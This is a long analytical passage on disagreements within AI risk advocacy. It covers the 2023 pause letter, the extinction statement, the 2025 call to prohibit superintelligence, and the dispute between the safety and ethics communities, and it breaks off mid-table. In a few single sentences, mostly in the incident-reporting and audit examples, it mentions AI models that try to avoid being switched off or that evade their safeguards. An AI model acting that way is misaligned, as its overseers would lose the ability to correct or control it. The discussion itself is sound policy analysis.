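Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter that did make a demand. It asked every lab for an immediate pause of "at least 6 months" in training models that would surpass GPT-4 (reproduced in Stein-Perlman, *FLI open letter*, 2023). More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). But the demand put off people at both ends of the range of p(doom) estimates, and several in the middle.

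Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter calling for it. He didn't sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces, and a limit on computing power that would fall over time. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

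IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* reported that LeCun tweeted his disagreement with the letter's premise and later deleted the tweet. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said he had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass human intelligence within a few decades. But he expected their designers to give them safe objectives, and thought it premature to plan for this before anyone had a blueprint, like designing seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist. He favoured regulating AI products and opposed regulating research.

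Yudkowsky and Ng both objected that a six-month pause was too short to matter. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and concluded that the world should stop for much longer. Ng imagined AGI taking fifty years, asked what good a pause would do with forty-nine and a half still to go, and concluded that the world shouldn't stop at all.

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei also declined to sign, although all three signed the extinction statement in May. Hassabis argued that only the signers would stop and that nobody would check on them. He also argued that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so that afterwards a lone programmer might be able to build what now takes a large company. Bill Gates opposed the pause too, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). He signed the May statement about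 seven weeks later. These men probably hadn't become much more worried in the meantime. Hassabis doubted that a pause would work, and people could sign the May statement without settling that question.

The wording of the pause letter also set only a minimum. One person who discussed it online noted that "at least" six months could mean an indefinite pause, so people who wanted a longer one had no reason not to sign. Another still refused, fearing that companies would later announce safety rules and tell critics that they had already agreed to resume on those terms. Yudkowsky had a similar worry, that the public would think a six-month moratorium could fix the problem. A minimum attracts signers less easily when it concerns a remedy than when it concerns how much attention a danger deserves, because people tend to take a proposed remedy as a claim that it is enough.

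### Signing without believing in the demand

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people, mostly early signers of the pause letter, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

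They signed for other reasons. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious despite competition, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, who worked on making existing models more reliable, would have been content with public attention even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, whose main worry was extinction, would have done a lot to persuade one more person to take the risk seriously. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, later told a conference that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause but wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023).

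The study received few replies, and none from people who had refused to sign, so it can't show what the other signers thought. It does show that a specific demand can also bring together people with different beliefs, provided they don't take it literally. The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not every signer agreed with them completely and that they didn't think full consensus was possible.

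The pause letter asked for a particular action and still divided people, which seems to go against Sunstein's account, since that might suggest particular actions unite people better than abstract priorities. But a worldwide halt to frontier training is a much bigger step than a ruling in one court case. It would require giving up a lot, and people disagree about how much risk it would remove, so their policy thresholds for it are far apart. Ng said he would support smaller steps, including transparency, auditing and public money for safety research. A letter asking for these might have attracted both him and many people with a high p(doom), though it would have made fewer headlines. The Future of Life Institute instead asked for more in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records.

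### Words that hide a disagreement

Members of an incompletely theorized agreement can know that their reasons differ, but other alliances depend on members not knowing how much they disagree. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls such a group a conflationary alliance, one held together by a term that its members understand differently. More people will agree that "X is important" when X can mean several things, because each person only has to value one of the meanings.

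Critch developed the idea from about thirty conversations, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, he lists 17 answers, from awareness of one's own thoughts to the sense of balance. Most people seemed surprised when he told them what others had said. He was reporting from memory, and one reviewer complained that the method couldn't support his conclusions about consciousness. But the political idea doesn't depend on those interviews. An alliance of this kind will tend to resist a clear definition, deliberately or from habit, because one would split it into factions.

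Critch names "safety" and "alignment" as other words that may work this way, but doesn't argue the case. The arguments over the pause provide some evidence for "safety". Ng thought that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than pausing, and cited newer chatbots' less toxic text as progress in getting AI to behave well. Yudkowsky, in his essay, used safety to mean "not killing literally everyone". Both could sign a petition for more spending on AI safety, then disagree about whether the money should go toward making chatbots less offensive or addressing the danger from superintelligence.

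The word "risk" is at least as broad. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Scott Niekum, a computer scientist who signed the May statement, spoke of threats ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe. Ng said he couldn't see a meaningful risk of extinction, then immediately listed bias and job losses among AI's risks. Critch has pressed people who mean existential risk to call it "AI x-risk". That term is clearer, but it would make a campaign less welcoming to anyone who had joined over bias or jobs.

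The word "control" may hide the sharpest disagreement. To someone worried about a runaway system, an AI is under control if it reliably does what its operators want. Lazar and colleagues worry more about the people who control the technology and use it to gather wealth and power. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its chief executive perfectly, the first person's problem would be solved, but Lazar and colleagues would have good reason to be more alarmed. Both might still have marched behind a banner calling for AI under human control.

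By this standard the May statement was fairly candid. Its title referred only to "AI risk", but its text named extinction, which has a much clearer meaning. A call to make "AI risk" a priority would probably have attracted more signers but shown the public less about what they believed. Schneier did sign because he misunderstood the statement, and he distanced himself from it once the headlines made the ordinary reading clear.

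### When vagueness helps and when it fails

The Center for AI Safety wanted to make it easier to talk about severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" that many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. If researchers are privately worried but each expects the others to laugh, they may all keep quiet. A public list of names can end that silence without changing anyone's estimate. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private.

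A specific probability would have made the statement harder for people with different estimates to sign. If the statement had put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, Hassabis could hardly have signed without inventing an estimate. That threshold would also have excluded more than half of the AI researchers surveyed later that year, since only 47% gave at least 10% even when the question included permanent disempowerment.

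Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. The statement's effect is uncertain because Downing Street and a White House strategy document had already mentioned extinction risk, as Lazar and colleagues point out. The signers had little say in how others used their names. Schneier was surprised by the press coverage and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

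People can support a law for different reasons, but the law has to specify what it requires. The May statement sets no requirements, and even the more specific pause letter would have needed more work to become law. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the Future of Life Institute suggested applying the pause to training runs that used more than a threshold amount of computation. Lawmakers would have had to choose that threshold, set a penalty for exceeding it, and decide who would measure the computation.

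Stix and Maas warn against agreeing only on a broad principle, such as that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". Almost anyone can endorse that principle, but it gives people nothing specific to carry out, as a certification scheme with named safety tests would. In their view, an agreement that stops at the principle discourages the allies from discussing their differences and produces no policy in return.

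A bill might require companies to report "serious safety incidents". A supporter whose p(doom) is 90% would want it to cover a model that tries to avoid being switched off in a test, even if nobody is hurt. A supporter at 1% who cares mainly about discrimination would want it to cover a hiring system that rejects qualified women. They can keep their coalition by listing both kinds of incident, but that makes the bill longer and adds opponents. They can also leave the definition to a regulator, but then they will have the same argument later before the regulator, and the companies' lawyers will take part.

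Even a precise agreement may not last. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially brittle, because people who have never examined their differences can't tell which future question will divide them. Allies who agreed on incident reports may split when the reports arrive and one of them asks for a pause. They therefore treat these agreements as stopgaps, but a stopgap can achieve a lot if its aim is narrow enough. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences largely continued to agree on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues and American officials. Their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those defences.

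## The split between banning superintelligence and regulating its development

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction alongside people who wanted to halt their companies' work. They could all sign it because it didn't address whether anyone should build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which opposed building it for now. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both statements, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the first.

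By then the AI safety community had been dividing over this question for some time. Some members want governments to ban superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the protest group PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which briefs legislators on extinction risk. Others expect companies to build superintelligence anyway and want to make the process safer. Many of them work in the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, or in policy groups. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes working with companies and think tanks as the movement's traditional approach and contrasts it with the direct action of a newer group, Stop AI.

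### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The prohibition would not affect most existing uses of AI.

The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Hinton and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) adds President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. More than 15,000 people signed within a day, and the total had passed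 71,000 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

A poll released with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the result by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may object to it for other reasons or have no opinion.

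Signers also disagreed about what they were asking for. Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He adds that if the loudest critics are right that superintelligence won't arrive within the next few years, the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time. Nate Soares of MIRI would have worded the statement differently but signed anyway.

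As Russell interprets it, the prohibition is close to a strict licensing law. The requirement for public support goes further, because without that support a superintelligence would stay banned even if every scientist thought it safe.

### Why some safety advocates didn't sign

Tegmark personally invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement*, a LessWrong post, argues that this was inconsistent, because Hassabis and Elon Musk had said they would slow down if they could and Amodei had wished for more time. The post questions their sincerity because they also insist that companies and countries could never coordinate, which it calls "an awfully convenient belief" for someone running an AI company. They may still sincerely believe this. Hassabis had made a similar objection to the pause letter in 2023.

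Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, supports thoughtful regulation of AI but found the statement vague and hard to put into practice, because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how work on it differs from other AI research. He also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, which he thinks would be terrible for safety. Someone else who had signed in 2023 accepted the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, noting that people had once opposed seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine.

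The policy writer Dean Ball argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of values can come before a plan, and asked why the kind of ban Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement than a ban on superintelligence. That seems right, but it is a stronger objection to particular ways of enforcing a ban than to saying one is needed.

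The list of signatures probably understates support inside the companies, because some people who agreed with the statement were afraid to sign. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Barak publicly encouraged OpenAI staff who agreed with the statement to sign and said they wouldn't suffer for it, but others replied that nobody could promise how future employers would react.

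A separate attempt to recruit alignment researchers, most of them outside the frontier companies, met different objections. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* responds to people who agreed that a ban would be desirable but declined to sign a sentence saying so. Some disliked an ambiguous word, and some worried that a ban would never end. Others wanted to save the community's "limited political capital" until after a catastrophe. The organisers replied that silence also does harm, because the public takes it as a sign that experts aren't worried. One reader thought the organisers should have asked researchers what they would sign before writing the sentence.

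### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark treated the list of signatures as evidence of a deeper division. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), he describes two camps:

- **Camp A, "Race to superintelligence safely"**, holds that someone will inevitably build superintelligence, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so its own company or country had better do so first.
- **Camp B, "Don't race to superintelligence"**, holds that racing is bad because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or deadly.

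Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which need clinical trials and independent approval before they can be sold. He thinks most people, including top decision-makers, don't know about this division and see only supporters and opponents of AI.

Several readers accepted that the disagreement was real but objected to the title. They argued that asking people which side they are on turns a policy question into an identity, which people will defend when they might otherwise have changed their minds. One cited climate change in the United States, where partisanship increased doubt about human-caused warming even as the evidence for it grew. Another replied that most countries had not polarised in this way, so American politics was a weak guide for an international movement.

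A defender of the post welcomed the division, arguing that the AI safety community had been a conflationary alliance whose members wanted opposite things. If one plan would kill everyone and the other wouldn't, the defender argued, making that difference clear mattered more than politeness between their supporters.

The most common complaint was that many people belong to neither camp. One commenter proposed a third group of people who are too uncertain to bet everything on either stopping the race or aligning superintelligence, and who want both efforts to have enough money and staff. Another called this group "fake", arguing that most people who claim to belong to it end up supporting the race. Others offered themselves as counterexamples, including one who was promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book while doing alignment research for a world in which the race continues.

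Camp B is divided between members who never want anyone to build superintelligence and members who want to wait until it can be built safely. PauseAI and Stop AI differ roughly along these lines, but one commenter argued that they are allies until a moratorium exists, since both need one first. In an informal LessWrong poll with about 30 voters, a global pause got the most support, a pause by one country or company got almost none, and most voters strongly opposed the option of never building AGI. The poll is too small to show much about the wider community, but its result doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

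Tegmark's distinction helps when asking whether companies should race under present conditions. It describes people less well, because it ties their answer to a separate question about binding law. Barak rejects the prohibition and wants regulation. Amodei didn't sign either, but has since called for a slowdown. Another commenter wanted governments to attempt global coordination and thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Someone in either camp could hold that position.

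### The case for demanding a ban

People who want a prohibition usually also think that campaigners should ask for one openly. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and under present conditions it would probably be disastrous.
2. Model testing, transparency rules and company safety research don't stop them, so most of the risk remains.
3. Such work also makes the race look responsible, and absorbs people and money that could otherwise go towards ending it.
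4. Legislators and the public will support a prohibition once somebody explains the danger plainly.
5. Campaigners should therefore demand a prohibition now.

The best-known case for expecting disaster is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to building superintelligence. Yudkowsky had earlier seemed close to giving up. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls an April 2022 post, supposedly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

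Reviewers who already took AI risk seriously were divided. Scott Alexander counts himself among the many "uncertain and confused" people in AI safety. In *Book Review*, he writes that he once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". The news site Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

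The philosopher William MacAskill disputed both the forecast and the strategy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said the book's strategy comes closer than his own to staking humanity's future on a single approach, because he wants to try many at once. His opponent had argued that even a 10% chance of ruin would condemn the race to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that the book makes a much stronger claim, and that he knew nobody who put the chance of ruin at 10% and thought a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it.

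ControlAI argues most forcefully that moderate work helps the race. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), by the originator of the group's lobbying campaign, says that a worried person can always find something respectable to do instead of warning the public. A donor can invest in Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to politicians. According to the post, no one planned this, but it delayed an honest public warning by ten years.

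ControlAI cites its campaign in Britain as evidence that plain speaking works. Experts had told the group that extinction and binding rules were outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can safely discuss. In just over a year, it briefed more than 150 lawmakers, of whom 112 backed its campaign. The group credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

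A critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 legislators, or about 5% of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models, and the post dismisses that kind of work as a distraction. Another reader added that politicians may sign a vague statement once the issue has their attention, but that they need to be persuaded to pass a law that costs companies a great deal of money.

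ControlAI's results show that British politicians were willing to hear about extinction, although its advisers had doubted they would be. It is still unknown whether asking for a ban achieves more than asking for outside testing, because nobody has compared the two under similar conditions.

### The case for asking for less

The opposing argument also has five steps.

1. An effective prohibition would need the cooperation of rival governments, which is unlikely soon.
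2. Cheaper safeguards would reduce the risk even while the race continues.
3. Companies and officials adopt safeguards when people they trust and can work with propose them.
4. Extreme demands damage that trust, even for safety advocates who didn't make them.
5. Advocates should therefore ask for things they can get.

A reader of Tegmark's post who leaned towards Camp A complained that Yudkowsky had not worked out the politics of a worldwide treaty, at a time when Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan. This reader would have taken the book's plan more seriously if it had resembled an existing arms agreement such as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban answer that humanity has held back from other tempting technologies, including human cloning. One commenter noted that after China banned for-profit tutoring in 2021, the industry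 shrank by about 80%, despite fierce competition between families. That shows a determined government can stop a race inside its own borders, which is easier than stopping one between governments.

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that develops safeguards for AI companies to use, defends working on measures that impose little burden. Shlegeris calls people who demand burdensome restrictions "radicals" and people like himself "moderates". His main point is that company staff know the subject and will notice a bad argument, while a campaigner who addresses the public has to compete for attention and seldom gets expert criticism. He concedes that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and he doesn't claim to settle which strategy is right.

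Yudkowsky replied that moderation had produced bad forecasts. He cited work from Open Philanthropy, including a median AGI date of around 2050 and a 5% estimate of the risk. He thought people had chosen these numbers partly because they sounded reasonable. He accepted other readers' correction of one detail in his account. One of them then pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate strategies. Shlegeris himself describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

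Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, offers the best evidence that extreme demands do harm. He refused to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. He says opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He also thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed.

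Disputes about PauseAI concern the same question. A critic in the effective altruism movement argued that rules on testing, chip registration and model security would slow development and make it safer, while a pause would only slow it. PauseAI's supporters replied that testing rules achieve little unless something stops development when a model fails. The critic also thought PauseAI's street protests made everyone who worried about AI look unserious, and said that protesters had called Altman and Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, he found a video of them shouting that Hassabis and Amodei were "reckless", which one reader considered tame for a protest, and he admitted that he might have misremembered.

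A proposal can seem extreme without calling for a ban. In 2023, the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying organisation in Washington, introduced itself on LessWrong and called for a federal regulator with broad powers over the most advanced AI. Critics predicted that the regulator would be ignorant and that companies would capture it, and they accused the group of understating how many developers its rules would affect. One critic said that LessWrong had been a "big tent" that included people who put the chance of doom at around 0.1%, and that people with high estimates and short timelines were now using it to push laws the others disliked. A defender of the proposal replied that he cared much more about saying what he believed than about holding the big tent together.

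Another participant suspected that the argument about bureaucracy was really about whether AI was dangerous enough to need a strong regulator. If so, estimates of p(doom) helped determine who took which side. But someone else pointed out that critics' beliefs about doom don't change whether a proposed law is flawed.

### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

A movement's extreme members can affect how its moderates fare, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. They can help the moderates, because a proposal for outside testing sounds modest beside a demand to shut down the industry. They can also hurt them if the public or officials see little difference between the two positions.

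No published experiment seems to have tested this on AI groups. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wrote in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. The lab's March 2026 trial, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, compared how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI, so it tested messages rather than factions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) concludes from an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that politicising AI makes it harder to mobilise people. This gives some support to the readers who feared that Tegmark's post would polarise the debate.

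The evidence from other movements is mixed, and much of it concerns climate activism. Researchers surveyed the British public before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more strongly. But among people who initially felt little connection with moderate climate groups, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less.

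Earlier experiments on several movements found that extreme protests seemed immoral to observers and made them less willing to support the cause. A later study of climate protests, reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that the backlash fell on the disruptive activists, while concern about climate change rose. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by openly distancing themselves from radicals.

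Moderate AI groups could therefore benefit from radical ones if people can tell them apart, but that may be difficult. In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026), but both faced questions about it. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had joined its public online chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages.

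The climate studies also differ from the AI dispute in their subject. Most compare tactics, such as vandalism and authorised marches, while the AI safety community is divided mainly over demands. The studies also measure public opinion, whereas people like Shlegeris depend on the trust of company staff and officials. A radical group could make outside testing more popular with voters while making companies less willing to talk to the testers.

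### The same estimate on opposite sides

If p(doom) determined which side people took, those with similar estimates would mostly end up together. The public figures don't fit that pattern well.

| Person | Estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Wants a worldwide halt |
| Hubinger | Above 10% for extinction within a decade; earlier, about 80% for existential risk | Leads alignment research at Anthropic |
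| Bengio | 20% | Signed the call for a prohibition |
| Hinton | 10–20%, after allowing for others' views | Signed the call for a prohibition |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Runs Anthropic and didn't sign |
| Nanda | At least 10% for extinction | Works at Google DeepMind |

Amodei's range includes Bengio's 20% and overlaps with Hinton's, and his definition of the outcome is about as broad as Bengio's. Yet Bengio and Hinton want a prohibition, while Amodei leads a company that is trying to build very powerful AI. Hubinger works for Amodei, but his older figure is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Amodei's. Someone who works for an AI company doesn't necessarily oppose a ban, and may have taken the job because they think a ban is unlikely.

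A simple calculation helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a campaign for safeguards has a 50% chance of success and would remove a tenth of the risk, while a campaign for a ban has a 5% chance of success and would remove half. For someone whose p(doom) is 20%, the safeguards campaign would lower it by an expected 1 percentage point (20% × 0.5 × 0.1) and the ban campaign by half a point (20% × 0.05 × 0.5). For someone at 80%, the figures are 4 points and 2. The safeguards campaign is the better choice for both people, because a higher p(doom) increases both figures by the same proportion. The ban campaign would become the better choice if they thought it had more than a 10% chance of success.

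This leaves out the downsides of each policy, which matter more to people with low estimates, as the threshold model showed. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how well safeguards work. Someone who thinks nobody can align a superintelligence will have a high p(doom) and expect little from safeguards. If the person at 80% thinks safeguards would remove only a fiftieth of the risk, the campaign for safeguards is worth 0.8 points to them and the ban is worth 2. High estimates and support for a ban may often go together because both follow from pessimism about alignment.

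Pessimism about politics can have the opposite effect. One commenter on Tegmark's post expected that humanity could neither stop the race nor control the result, but still spent most of their effort on alignment in case a ban failed and some safety work succeeded. In the dispute over PauseAI, the critic said the group's position made sense only if the chance of extinction was extremely high. A supporter replied that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable in any other industry, although the supporter's own estimate was much higher.

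Some of the hostility between the sides has little to do with probabilities or policy. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted slower AI development, as pause campaigners did. But he wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that there was "much more disagreement on vibes and culture" than on substance. His example was whether AI safety researchers should pay for ChatGPT. He thought their payments brought OpenAI a negligible amount of money.

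## Alliances with groups whose main concern is not extinction

The people arguing over a ban on superintelligence mostly agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Few people outside the AI safety community share that view, and the community is too small to get laws passed by itself. Its possible partners include unions, churches, parents' groups, consumer advocates and the AI ethics community. The ethics community had wanted tighter rules for AI companies for years, so it looked like a natural ally, but in 2023 the two communities quarrelled in public.

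### The quarrel of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues about the harms of large language models. Three days later they rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the people AI is hurting now. Their examples included artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' outputs.

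They also objected to describing AI as a mind with its own aims, because this shifts the blame from the company to the machine. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them responsible for what their products produce. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

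Gebru and colleagues were closer to the pause campaigners on one point than either side seemed to notice. They denied that the race to build larger models was inevitable and that people could choose only its speed. Tegmark later said much the same on behalf of the people he called Camp B.

After the extinction statement came out in May, critics repeated the charge that such warnings distract from present harm. One, quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, said the warnings distracted both the public and regulators. In a June editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

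Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, answered for the safety side in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They said distraction was the most common complaint they heard, but argued that present and future harms have the same root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI that reliably does what its makers intend. For example, a health system meant to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because of racism, less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability, which leads organisations to deploy systems before checking them properly.

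The comparison is a good one, because alignment researchers also fear that much more powerful systems will pursue a flawed stand-in for the real goal. But it does less to answer the complaint about priorities. The health system could use a better measure of need than spending, which would help patients immediately but do nothing about superintelligence. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and propose four measures that would serve both: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects.

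### What the two communities disagree about

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe the stereotypes of the AI safety and AI ethics communities and explain why many people fit neither. They suggest that one root difference is the probability each side gives to AI escaping human control. The safety community generally thinks developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while the ethics community thinks the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

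This difference affects how urgent each side thinks the problem is, where it wants money to go and which rules it considers proportionate. It also affects trust, because people who find a danger absurd tend to look for another motive in those who warn about it. Bristow and colleagues note that talk of extinction can benefit a company by making its product sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and moving the conversation away from copyright and surveillance.

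The communities also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to want to protect the most people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put people who are already disadvantaged first. Two people with the same p(doom) of 5% could therefore choose different careers, one working on alignment and the other on reducing bias in hiring software.

Yet both communities think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both want governments to regulate those companies. So a person's p(doom) is a better guide to which community they belong to than to their view of regulation. Bristow and colleagues drew on published arguments and private comments, but didn't count how many people hold each view.

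*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024), by two CSET researchers, recommends six policies that both communities could support for their own reasons. The table lists them with illustrative examples.

| Policy | Against present harms | Against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| More AI expertise in government | Officials can check software that a welfare office wants to buy | Officials can judge a company's claim that its new model is safe |
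| Better ways to measure AI systems | Buyers can compare systems for bias | Regulators can compare models for dangerous abilities |
| Independent audits | Auditors find discrimination that the seller missed | Auditors find that a model can evade its safeguards |
| Public tracking of incidents | Wrongful fraud accusations come to light | Small losses of control serve as early warnings |
| Disclosure of training data, tests and risk management | Artists learn whether a company used their work | Outsiders learn about risks that the company found |
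| Clear liability | Victims can claim compensation | Companies have a reason to avoid accidents |

Of the six measures, liability is the weakest protection against extinction, because no one would be left to sue. It could still help prevent smaller accidents that might happen first.

All six are mild compared with a licence, a pause or a prohibition. They would give Gebru and colleagues much of what they asked for in 2023. A person whose p(doom) is 80% would welcome them too but still think most of the danger remained. Such an alliance could form easily but come under strain once the shared demands became law.

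Arnold and Toner argue for an alliance partly on defensive grounds. While the two communities criticised each other, technology companies were lobbying against both. They mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy".

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction charge is a claim about cause and effect, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the supposed effects may have other causes. For instance, if investment in AI rose along with warnings about extinction, ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the warnings. Even if the warnings did increase investment, they wouldn't necessarily have drawn attention away from present harms.

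Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the charge, that people who read about existential risk care less about immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introduction. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

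Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from these harms, the changes should be negative.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating (scale) | Change | Adjusted p-value |
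|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
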